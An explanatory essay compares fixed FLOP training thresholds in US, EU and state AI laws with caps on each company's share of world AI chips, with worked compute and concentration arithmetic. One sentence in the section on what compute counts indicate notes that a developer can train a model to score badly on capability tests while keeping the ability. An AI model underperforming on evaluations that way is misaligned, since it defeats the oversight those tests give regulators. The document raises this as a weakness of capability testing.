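# Fixed FLOP thresholds and market-share caps as limits on AI computing power

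## How AI computing power is measured and limited

Limits on AI computing power attach legal consequences to the amount of calculation that goes into an AI model, or to the amount of AI hardware a company holds. A model such as one that runs a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by passing data through the model repeatedly, and the largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control this hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, whereas people can copy data and algorithms freely.

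Most laws on advanced AI set a fixed threshold for the number of operations used to train one model. The US executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. A share cap would instead limit each company to a percentage, such as 20%, of the world's AI computing power. Comparing the two requires converting units, because a threshold measures work done on a model and a share cap measures equipment.

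### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. For example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). In a week at that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

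The abbreviations for total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. The 2023 order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for data centres, but Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note to clients, gives both in "FLOPs". A data centre exactly at its threshold would need a million seconds at full speed, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

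Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to calculate it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. The other method starts from the model:

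training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Running the token forward through the model takes about two of these, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

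The second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. That figure implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A fuller calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both figures are above the European threshold and below the American one. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. A difference that large can make it unclear whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

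Sources also disagree somewhat about which operations to count. The preamble to the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to that run's computation when they wrote. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so constantly re-measuring the total would be impractical. However, Erben and colleagues put the later stages of training at about 20% of the computing budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning.

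### Chips and stocks of chips

Training compute is a property of a model. The compute stock of a company, or of the world, is all the AI chips it holds at a given time, weighted by performance because chips differ a good deal in speed. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses other chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts chips into H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset. It divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, with both measured on 8-bit numbers where the chip supports them. (Numbers stored in fewer bits allow faster but less exact arithmetic.) Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as less than one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts some 700,000 Trainium2s at a campus in Indiana into about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

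Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the cumulative worldwide total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this estimate to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of these chips from cloud companies, so a count by owner lists them under other companies.

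US export rules use a different measure for individual chips, called total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware summarises the calculation as a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, it performs half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long, so the score is the same. If a chip's score varies with the number format, the rules use the highest value, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

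Under the export controls of October 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also had high enough performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is almost ten times the lower threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also meet a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X, at 20,800, is just below the TPP limit.

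Regulators can also add up total processing performance (TPP) across shipments. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

A company's measured share of the world's computing power can depend on which number format is used to rate chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, while the H100 and H200 do not support 4-bit arithmetic. A rule that rated every chip at its fastest format would therefore give owners of B300s a larger share than a rule based on 8-bit speeds.

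### From operations to a share of the world's chips

Converting a FLOP threshold into a number of chips requires an assumption about useful speed, which here is 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100. This amounts to 40% utilisation, since the chip's peak is close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which Erben and colleagues describe as the industry's standard format for training.

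At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s. Those chips are 0.29% of an illustrative world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* put the stock at that level at the time of its projections. Against the newer estimate of 15 million, the share falls to 0.19%.

Utilisation affects the result more than the size of the chip stock does. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 58,000 chips at 20% utilisation and about 19,000 at 60%. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes a tenth as many chips at any given utilisation, or about 2,900 at the assumed speed.

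The same calculation can convert a market share into FLOP. A company with 20% of the illustrative stock would hold 2 million H100-equivalents. If it used all of them to train one model for 100 days, at the same useful speed, it would perform about 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 70 times the threshold in the 2023 order. This is an upper bound, since a company is unlikely to use its whole stock on one model when it also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. A developer with well under 1% of the world's chips can exceed a 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a 20% cap would not restrict that developer.

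### Fixed or relative, trigger or ceiling

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and a 20% share cap differ in two separate ways, which are how the limit is set and what happens when a company reaches it. A fixed threshold stays the same until someone changes it, while a relative limit moves with another quantity, such as the world's compute stock or the size of the largest model. A trigger imposes duties, such as reporting or testing, on companies that exceed it, while a ceiling prohibits them from exceeding it.

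The two distinctions are independent, which gives four kinds of rule:

| | Trigger: duties apply above the line | Ceiling: nobody may cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed number** | The AI Act's line at 10^25 FLOP | A treaty ban on training any model above a set number of FLOP |
| **Relative number** | A frontier-connected threshold, for example one-tenth of the largest known training run | A cap on each company's holdings at a percentage of the world's compute stock |

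The 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act both set FLOP thresholds that trigger duties for developers. A company above the US threshold had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model and share the results of safety tests. The European duties include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Neither threshold was a cap, so a developer that met its duties could train a model ten or a hundred times larger.

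The treaty ban in the top right is hypothetical. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related idea, "compute caps" enforced by physical limits on the connections between chips, but they present it as one option to explore and disagree among themselves about which of their options would be desirable. In the bottom right, the US export rule of January 2026 sets a kind of relative ceiling, under which shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule limits sales of a product but doesn't limit the share of the world's chips that any one company may hold.

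The usual objections concern different features of these rules. The objection that 10^25 FLOP will soon describe an ordinary model concerns the fixed number, and it would apply equally to a treaty ban at 10^25. The objection that a share cap would stop a successful company from expanding concerns the ceiling. A legislature could address it by keeping the percentage but making it a trigger, so that a company with more than 20% of the world's stock had to report its holdings and submit to inspection but could still buy chips.

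Mistakes also do more harm with a ceiling than with a trigger. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork, whereas a ceiling at the same level would prevent the developer from building the model. Heim and Koessler reason similarly. They treat training compute as a crude proxy for risk and want thresholds to act as a first filter, with closer study of the model deciding which safeguards it needs. They accept precautionary safeguards that start at a threshold, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

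A trigger can act as a ceiling in practice. The 2023 export controls formally required companies only to apply for a licence to export advanced chips, but CSET expected the government to refuse most applications for China, which would make the requirement work much like a ban.

### Dangerous models and concentrated power

One main purpose of rules on computing power is to identify models that may be dangerous, such as those that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, before their developers release them. Training compute is a suitable measure for this because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and developers can estimate how much compute a run will use before it begins.

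The second purpose is to keep a few owners from controlling too much computing power, a scarce resource, regardless of what any particular model can do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development within and between countries as a possible use of compute policy. They also warn that control over computing power could itself centralise power with whoever exercises it.

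A measure suited to tracking concentration can be a poor guide to model size, and vice versa. The 29,000 chips in the calculation above are too few to raise concerns about concentration, but they could train a model that the 2023 order would have covered. A company with many chips may not use them to train large models. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and that Google rents others to cloud customers. A count of a company's chips includes all of this hardware, while a threshold on training compute applies only to models trained on it.

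## The case for a fixed number of operations

A regulator who wants to examine a dangerous model before its release has to identify it before anyone knows what it can do, but by then the developer already knows roughly how many operations the training will take. Heim and Koessler base their case for FLOP thresholds on having this estimate early, as do Pistillo and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. Both want the number to act as a trigger, while other writers would use a fixed number as a ceiling and have their own reasons for wanting it to be exact.

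### Counting before and after training

Suppose that a developer plans a language model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter for each token, training will take:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer can make this calculation alone, months before training starts, from the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens. Training the model will take 3.6 times the European threshold but well under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need almost 42 trillion tokens.

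Large training runs cost so much that developers have to estimate the compute carefully for their own budgets, and a regulator can use those estimates. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the developer can also take precautions during training, such as tightening security before the model is worth stealing.

After training, an outsider can check the figure against cloud billing records, because cloud companies charge by the chip-hour. At a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100, the example model would take 25 million chip-hours, and the records would show whether the developer rented about that much time. The cloud company wouldn't need to see the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely.

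CSET is less confident about such checks. The industry has no accounting standard for compute, and even the divisions of one company may keep their records differently, which makes an audit difficult. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard exists but consider the details unimportant, because the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. Their reasoning works for a model far from a threshold. If the estimate for the example model were off by up to a factor of two, the true figure would be between 1.8 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25, and the model would stay on the same side of both thresholds. But the same error could put a model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 over the European threshold.

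### What the count indicates about a model

Regulators care about the number of operations because models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions (such as its guess at the next word in a text) are from the real data. Researchers have measured this relationship many times and call it a scaling law. Models with lower loss generally perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, either because someone misuses it or because many people rely on it when it fails.

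Practical abilities improve less smoothly than loss does. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Pistillo and colleagues respond that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. If abilities can appear without warning, a regulator has reason to examine every model trained with an unusually large amount of compute, including those with no known dangerous ability.

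The count is also hard to evade by simple means, because a developer that uses fewer operations with the same methods gets a weaker model. A capability test is easier to evade, since a developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to score badly without losing the underlying ability.

However, developers can move computation from training to use. A model that works through a problem at length, or answers it several times and picks the best answer, can match a model that had more training. Pistillo and colleagues recognise that equally capable systems could therefore have lower training totals. They consider also counting the compute used for each answer, but find this impractical because developers rarely publish the data.

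Finally, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a price of $1.80 per hour for an H100, which they call optimistic. At the same price and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments. University groups and start-ups could rarely spend such sums when the thresholds were set, so a regulator could exempt them without having to define a small company, although this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

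Other measures of a model do worse on at least one of these points. The number of users is unknown before release. Parameters are easy to count, but some designs add them without adding much ability, and developers can remove them from a finished model with little loss. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, and both papers want regulators to use them. But the tests require a trained model, small changes in a question's wording can change their results, and they can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability.

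### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want a threshold to act only as a first filter because compute predicts risk much less reliably than it predicts loss. Their argument links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is imperfect.

They apply the principle that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive, reversible duties, while a precise one can justify costly, lasting duties. They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Regulators in other fields already work in two steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and fully assesses the ecological risk only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although such a platform may turn out to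 be harmless.

A filter of this kind will miss some dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours when researchers had it search for poisons instead. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many laboratories that pose no particular danger.

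Another problem is that models can improve after the main training run. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to software tools can raise a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler propose lowering the threshold from the start, by a factor of about ten, to leave room for these improvements. A lower threshold would catch more harmless models, which is tolerable if the only consequence is a report and some tests.

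Many harms from AI have little to do with training compute. Even a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright. Heim and Koessler therefore present the threshold as one part of a legal framework in which most of the rules would apply regardless of training compute. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want regulators to combine the threshold with other tools, such as capability tests and incident reports.

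### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, issued by the White House in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Because the order counted both kinds of operation, developers couldn't avoid the rule by switching from floating-point to integer (whole-number) arithmetic. Heim and Koessler recommend the same wording for the EU, whose threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

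A company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, how it protected the process from attack, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how it kept those weights safe. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance on testing appeared, the reports had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence campaigns and self-replication. The order didn't require companies to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler expected them to do so anyway, because reporting no tests would look irresponsible.

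The lower biological threshold was meant to catch models that a general filter misses. However, Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology at all, because researchers had not established scaling laws there as firmly as for language models, and data quality matters more. Pistillo and colleagues add that an outsider would struggle to verify how much of a training set was biological. A developer that mixed gene sequences with ordinary text could also dispute whether it had used "primarily" biological data.

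The order separately covered data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between their machines. Anyone who acquired or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power. About 100,000 H100s have that capacity when working with 16-bit numbers. A developer could cross the model threshold while staying well below the data-centre threshold, because 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

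This mattered little for American developers, who had to report the model anyway. But the order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, and its interim test for such a model required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer with 29,000 H100s would have met the first condition but not the second, so the cloud company would not have had to report it.

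The Commerce Department proposed a rule on developers' reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and issued another that required agencies to review their actions under the first. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order because lawmakers elsewhere had begun to copy it.

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The two weeks can start before training ends, because the duty also covers models that a provider expects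 to exceed the threshold.

The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of its users or the quality of its training data. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. This arrangement is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

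Providers in the category must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its equipment against attack. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and codes of practice fill in the details. Heim and Koessler want the codes to match safeguards to test results, so that two models with the same compute could face different requirements. They think the threshold is too crude to determine the safeguards as well as which models get a first inspection.

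The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the numbers. They also set a second, lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. It applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images, among other outputs. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The preamble to the AI Act associates general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with exactly a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and the draft threshold after 1.7 trillion.

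The guidelines' annex accepts estimates of compute based on either the hardware or the model's architecture, but the total depends more on what the provider includes. The Act's preamble counts the work of generating artificial training data, so the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example is only part of the total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer used another model of 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of training text, that would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2%, which is negligible. For a small model trained on the output of a large one, generating the data can take more compute than the training run.

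Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act would be unworkable if each of them took on a provider's full duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the example model, one-third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning at that scale can still give a model a dangerous ability, so the rule is simple but leaves some risky modifications uncovered.

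The main revision of the Act so far has kept the 10^25 figure. This amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus", applies from 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems and changes several definitions, but a law firm's account of it on Mondaq lists no change to the compute threshold.

### The number in other laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill treated a fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning in the total. The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet a revenue test.

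New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act also use 10^26. A developer can therefore use one calculation to check whether it reaches the threshold in several jurisdictions, although the laws attach different duties to the result and don't all count the same operations.

### A fixed number as a ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban, whereas these laws only require monitoring. The draft treaty would bar states from developing, possessing or using any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, whether for civilian or military purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states would have to regulate developers through measures such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A new international agency could lift the moratorium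 if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and more powerful systems safely.

The treaty would have outlawed models that were already on sale. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the proposed limit. Banning models at such a low threshold conflicts with Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter rules need higher thresholds. Miotti and Wasil also call compute an imperfect proxy, but if nobody can tell in advance which large model will be catastrophic, they would rather forbid many harmless models than permit the dangerous one.

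*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the ceiling a thousand times higher, limiting the total computation that goes into any AI output to 10^27 FLOP. That was more than any known training run had used at the time. A second limit would cap the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Without this limit, a developer could stay under 10^27 FLOP and compensate by running the model on an enormous cluster, a shift from training to use that a training threshold misses. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

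Both proposals need a number that leaves little room for interpretation, because each country has to be sure its rivals are complying. Aguirre separates AI development that governments should manage from development they should prohibit. Regulators can manage a grey area with licences and expert judgement. A prohibition between rival states has to be "as crisp as possible", since a country that suspects cheating will be tempted to cheat too. The treaty draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, but inspectors could argue for years about whether a given system qualified. Inspectors can compare a count of operations with a limit while training is still under way. The draft's emergency plans depend on this check, because they require states to be able to stop a training run just before or after it crosses the limit.

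Hardware could also enforce a numerical limit. In Aguirre's scheme, chips would keep a secure record of the operations they perform, and a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. Chips can stop after a set number of operations, though they can't measure how intelligent a model is. Since advanced chips come from so few suppliers, governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

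How much monitoring is needed depends on the limit governments choose. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Operations | Where the number appears | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Treaty draft: regulation begins | Less than one |
| 10^23 | EU: general-purpose models; 2023 US order: biological models | 29 |
| 10^24 | Treaty draft: ban | 290 |
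| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk; Aguirre: reporting | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order, SB 53, RAISE Act, South Korea | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ban | 290,000 |

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that recommends a national compute cap, argues that a cap is feasible because only a few major data centres are powerful enough for advanced AI. This argument is persuasive for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, because reaching it would take 290,000 H100s, which are about 2% of the world's stock and hard to hide. It is much less persuasive for the treaty draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could reach with 290 chips. A single H100 would pass the draft's lower threshold in a month.

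Neither proposal bases its number on evidence about where the danger starts. Aguirre says a larger or smaller limit might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute, and concedes that better algorithms could make a lower one necessary. He intends the limit to prevent the development of systems far more capable than people. He considers it too blunt to prevent human-level AI, for which he relies on licensing and on making developers legally liable for harm.

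Even an exact threshold must define which operations count. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, although most developers train with 16-bit numbers. Read literally, their definition would exclude most of the computation the treaty is meant to limit.

Aguirre's definition, in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, is far broader. It covers every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any other model that supplied its data. It excludes failed experiments that a person discarded, and computation that went into material before a human made a "significant change" to it. Deciding which changes are significant requires some of the judgement that a fixed number was supposed to remove.

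The choice of definition can change the total by a factor of fifty. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by the 400-billion-parameter model in the first example. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, which is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the generation of the trillion tokens, as the AI Act's preamble does, gives 1.5 × 10^24. Aguirre would also add the training of the larger model, for a total of about 3.8 × 10^25. His scheme would require the developer to report the model, while under the AI Act it would be at 15% of the threshold for systemic risk.

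## The case for capping each company's share of world AI compute

A company that kept each of its models below a training threshold could still own most of the world's AI chips. It could train hundreds of permitted models at once or run millions of copies of a single one, and neither the 2023 US order nor the AI Act would have limited how much hardware it bought. A share cap would limit this. The argument for a cap is that concentrated computing power is dangerous in itself, because it gives its owner power over everyone else.

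### Power as a proportion

A company's power over others depends partly on how much compute they have. Suppose one H100 can run one AI worker, meaning a copy of a model that does research or office work. In a world with 10 million H100s, a company with 2 million could run 2 million workers, and everyone else could run 8 million. If the world's stock grew to 100 million while the company's stayed the same, everyone else could run 98 million workers, 49 times as many as the company. Rivals could then win customers from it, and governments could more easily defend their systems against it.

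If the danger lies in a company's share of world compute, a rule should limit that share. A fixed cap of 2 million chips per company would require at least five owners if the world had 10 million chips and at least fifty if it had 100 million. It would have allowed a monopoly when the world had only 2 million. A 20% cap requires at least five owners in all three cases.

This difference is large because computing grows so quickly. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* reports that the compute used to train leading systems grew 350 million-fold over thirteen years, an average of about 4.5-fold a year. That figure is for single training runs, not the chip stock, but any absolute limit on hardware would also become outdated as chips improve, while a cap of one-fifth of the total would adjust automatically.

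*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme case of relative power. People who seize power normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that did their work could remove that check. One danger the paper describes is that a few people in a company or government gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, strategy or weapons design. Those systems would be less useful for a coup if the people resisting it had them too.

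Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties and check their models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. These measures spread access to AI or restrict its use, but don't limit how many chips a company may own.

A cap on chips would address exclusive access only if a company's share of the world's chips were a good guide to its share of the world's AI capability. It may not be, because better algorithms can get more capability from the same chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using less than 12% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could have made a breakthrough that nobody else had while staying well below a 20% cap. The company would still have its lead, though the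 cap would limit how many copies of the new system it could run, and so how quickly it could exploit that lead.

### What the antimonopoly literature recommends

Work on competition law raises similar worries. Vipra and West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that scarce computing power strengthens the companies that already dominate the technology industry, both economically and politically. Start-ups need computing credits or contracts from these companies before they can build a large model. Vipra and West doubt that public spending on computing would change this by itself, noting that an early plan for a US national research resource would have amounted to a few contracts with the same large cloud companies. They cite a precedent for dealing with monopoly power over infrastructure, namely rules that require a company to treat all its customers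 alike.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) gives the most detailed legal argument. It divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and finds the first two highly concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Vanderbilt University (2023) put Nvidia's share of the AI processor market at 80% to 95%.

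A company that controls one layer can use it to favour its own products in the next, for example by charging rival model developers more for computing. Narechania and Sitaraman also describe harms beyond prices. If many services depend on one supplier, its failure becomes a national security problem. Companies with large profits can lobby against regulation, and a few model providers could strongly influence what people read. These political harms are close to the concern behind a share cap.

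Their remedies are different from a cap, though. One is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake, because they might favour their own cargo over their customers'. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a company from both selling cloud computing and developing models. A weaker rule would let a company do both but require it to offer computing to everyone on the same terms. While chips remain scarce, regulators could also require chip designers and manufacturers to treat their customers equally. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a publicly run cloud and rules that make it easier to switch between cloud companies.

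A cloud company with 40% of the world's chips could comply with all of these rules. Narechania and Sitaraman take several of their tools from utility law, which often allows an industry to have few suppliers and regulates how they behave. Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has some features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. If this is also true of owning chips, a cap would make computing more expensive by dividing the chips among more companies than is efficient.

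Other proposals also don't specify a percentage. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* recommends that US policy aim for more competition among computing providers. A paper for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, recommends an international agreement under which governments would invest in open forms of computing, so that public money doesn't reward concentration. The "global compute cap" in the treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil limits the size of a model, not a company's market share.

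No one seems to have developed a proposal to limit each company to a percentage of the world's AI compute. The share cap is therefore inferred from these arguments, and figures such as 20% are illustrations. Narechania and Sitaraman give two reasons that would support a cap. They prefer rules that shape a market in advance to lawsuits that start after a company has become dominant, when the damage may be hard to undo. They also prefer structural rules to rules about conduct, because regulators can more easily tell whether a company is in a forbidden business than whether it treats its customers fairly. A cap would act in advance and wouldn't require anyone to judge a company's conduct, although regulators would have to measure the world's total AI compute.

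### What a cap guarantees

Some consequences of a cap follow from arithmetic alone, provided that every company obeys it. Let s be the cap, written as a fraction, and let x₁ to xₙ be the shares of the n companies that hold all the world's chips. The shares add up to 1 and none is larger than s, so:

1 = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ n × s, and therefore n ≥ 1/s

At 20%, there must be at least five holders. At 30%, 1/s is 3.33, so there must be at least four.

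The number of holders is a crude measure of concentration, because it counts a company with 1% of the chips the same as one with 20%. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Squaring gives large companies more weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. A cap also limits this index. Since no share is larger than s, the square of each share is at most s times the share itself:

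index = 10,000 × (x₁² + … + xₙ²) ≤ 10,000 × s × (x₁ + … + xₙ) = 10,000 × s

With a 20% cap, the index can't exceed 2,000, and it reaches that level only if five companies hold 20% each. When 1/s isn't a whole number, the companies can't all be exactly at the cap, so the highest possible index is lower than the formula gives. With a 30% cap, for example, the most concentrated arrangement is three companies at 30% and one at 10%, which scores 2,800 instead of 3,000.

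| Cap | Fewest possible holders | Highest possible index | Fewest holders with a majority between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | 2,800 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 2,500 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 18% | 6 | 1,720 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |

A 20% cap also means everyone else together has at least four times as much compute as the largest company. In the example of AI workers, no company could run more than one worker for every four that the rest of the world could run.

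A 20% cap could still leave start-ups, universities and other countries with no AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, an average of 14.2% each, and the cap would allow them to reach 100%. Preventing that would require a lower cap or a separate limit on the largest companies' combined share.

### Comparison with US merger rules

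US competition law already uses both measures. The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market.

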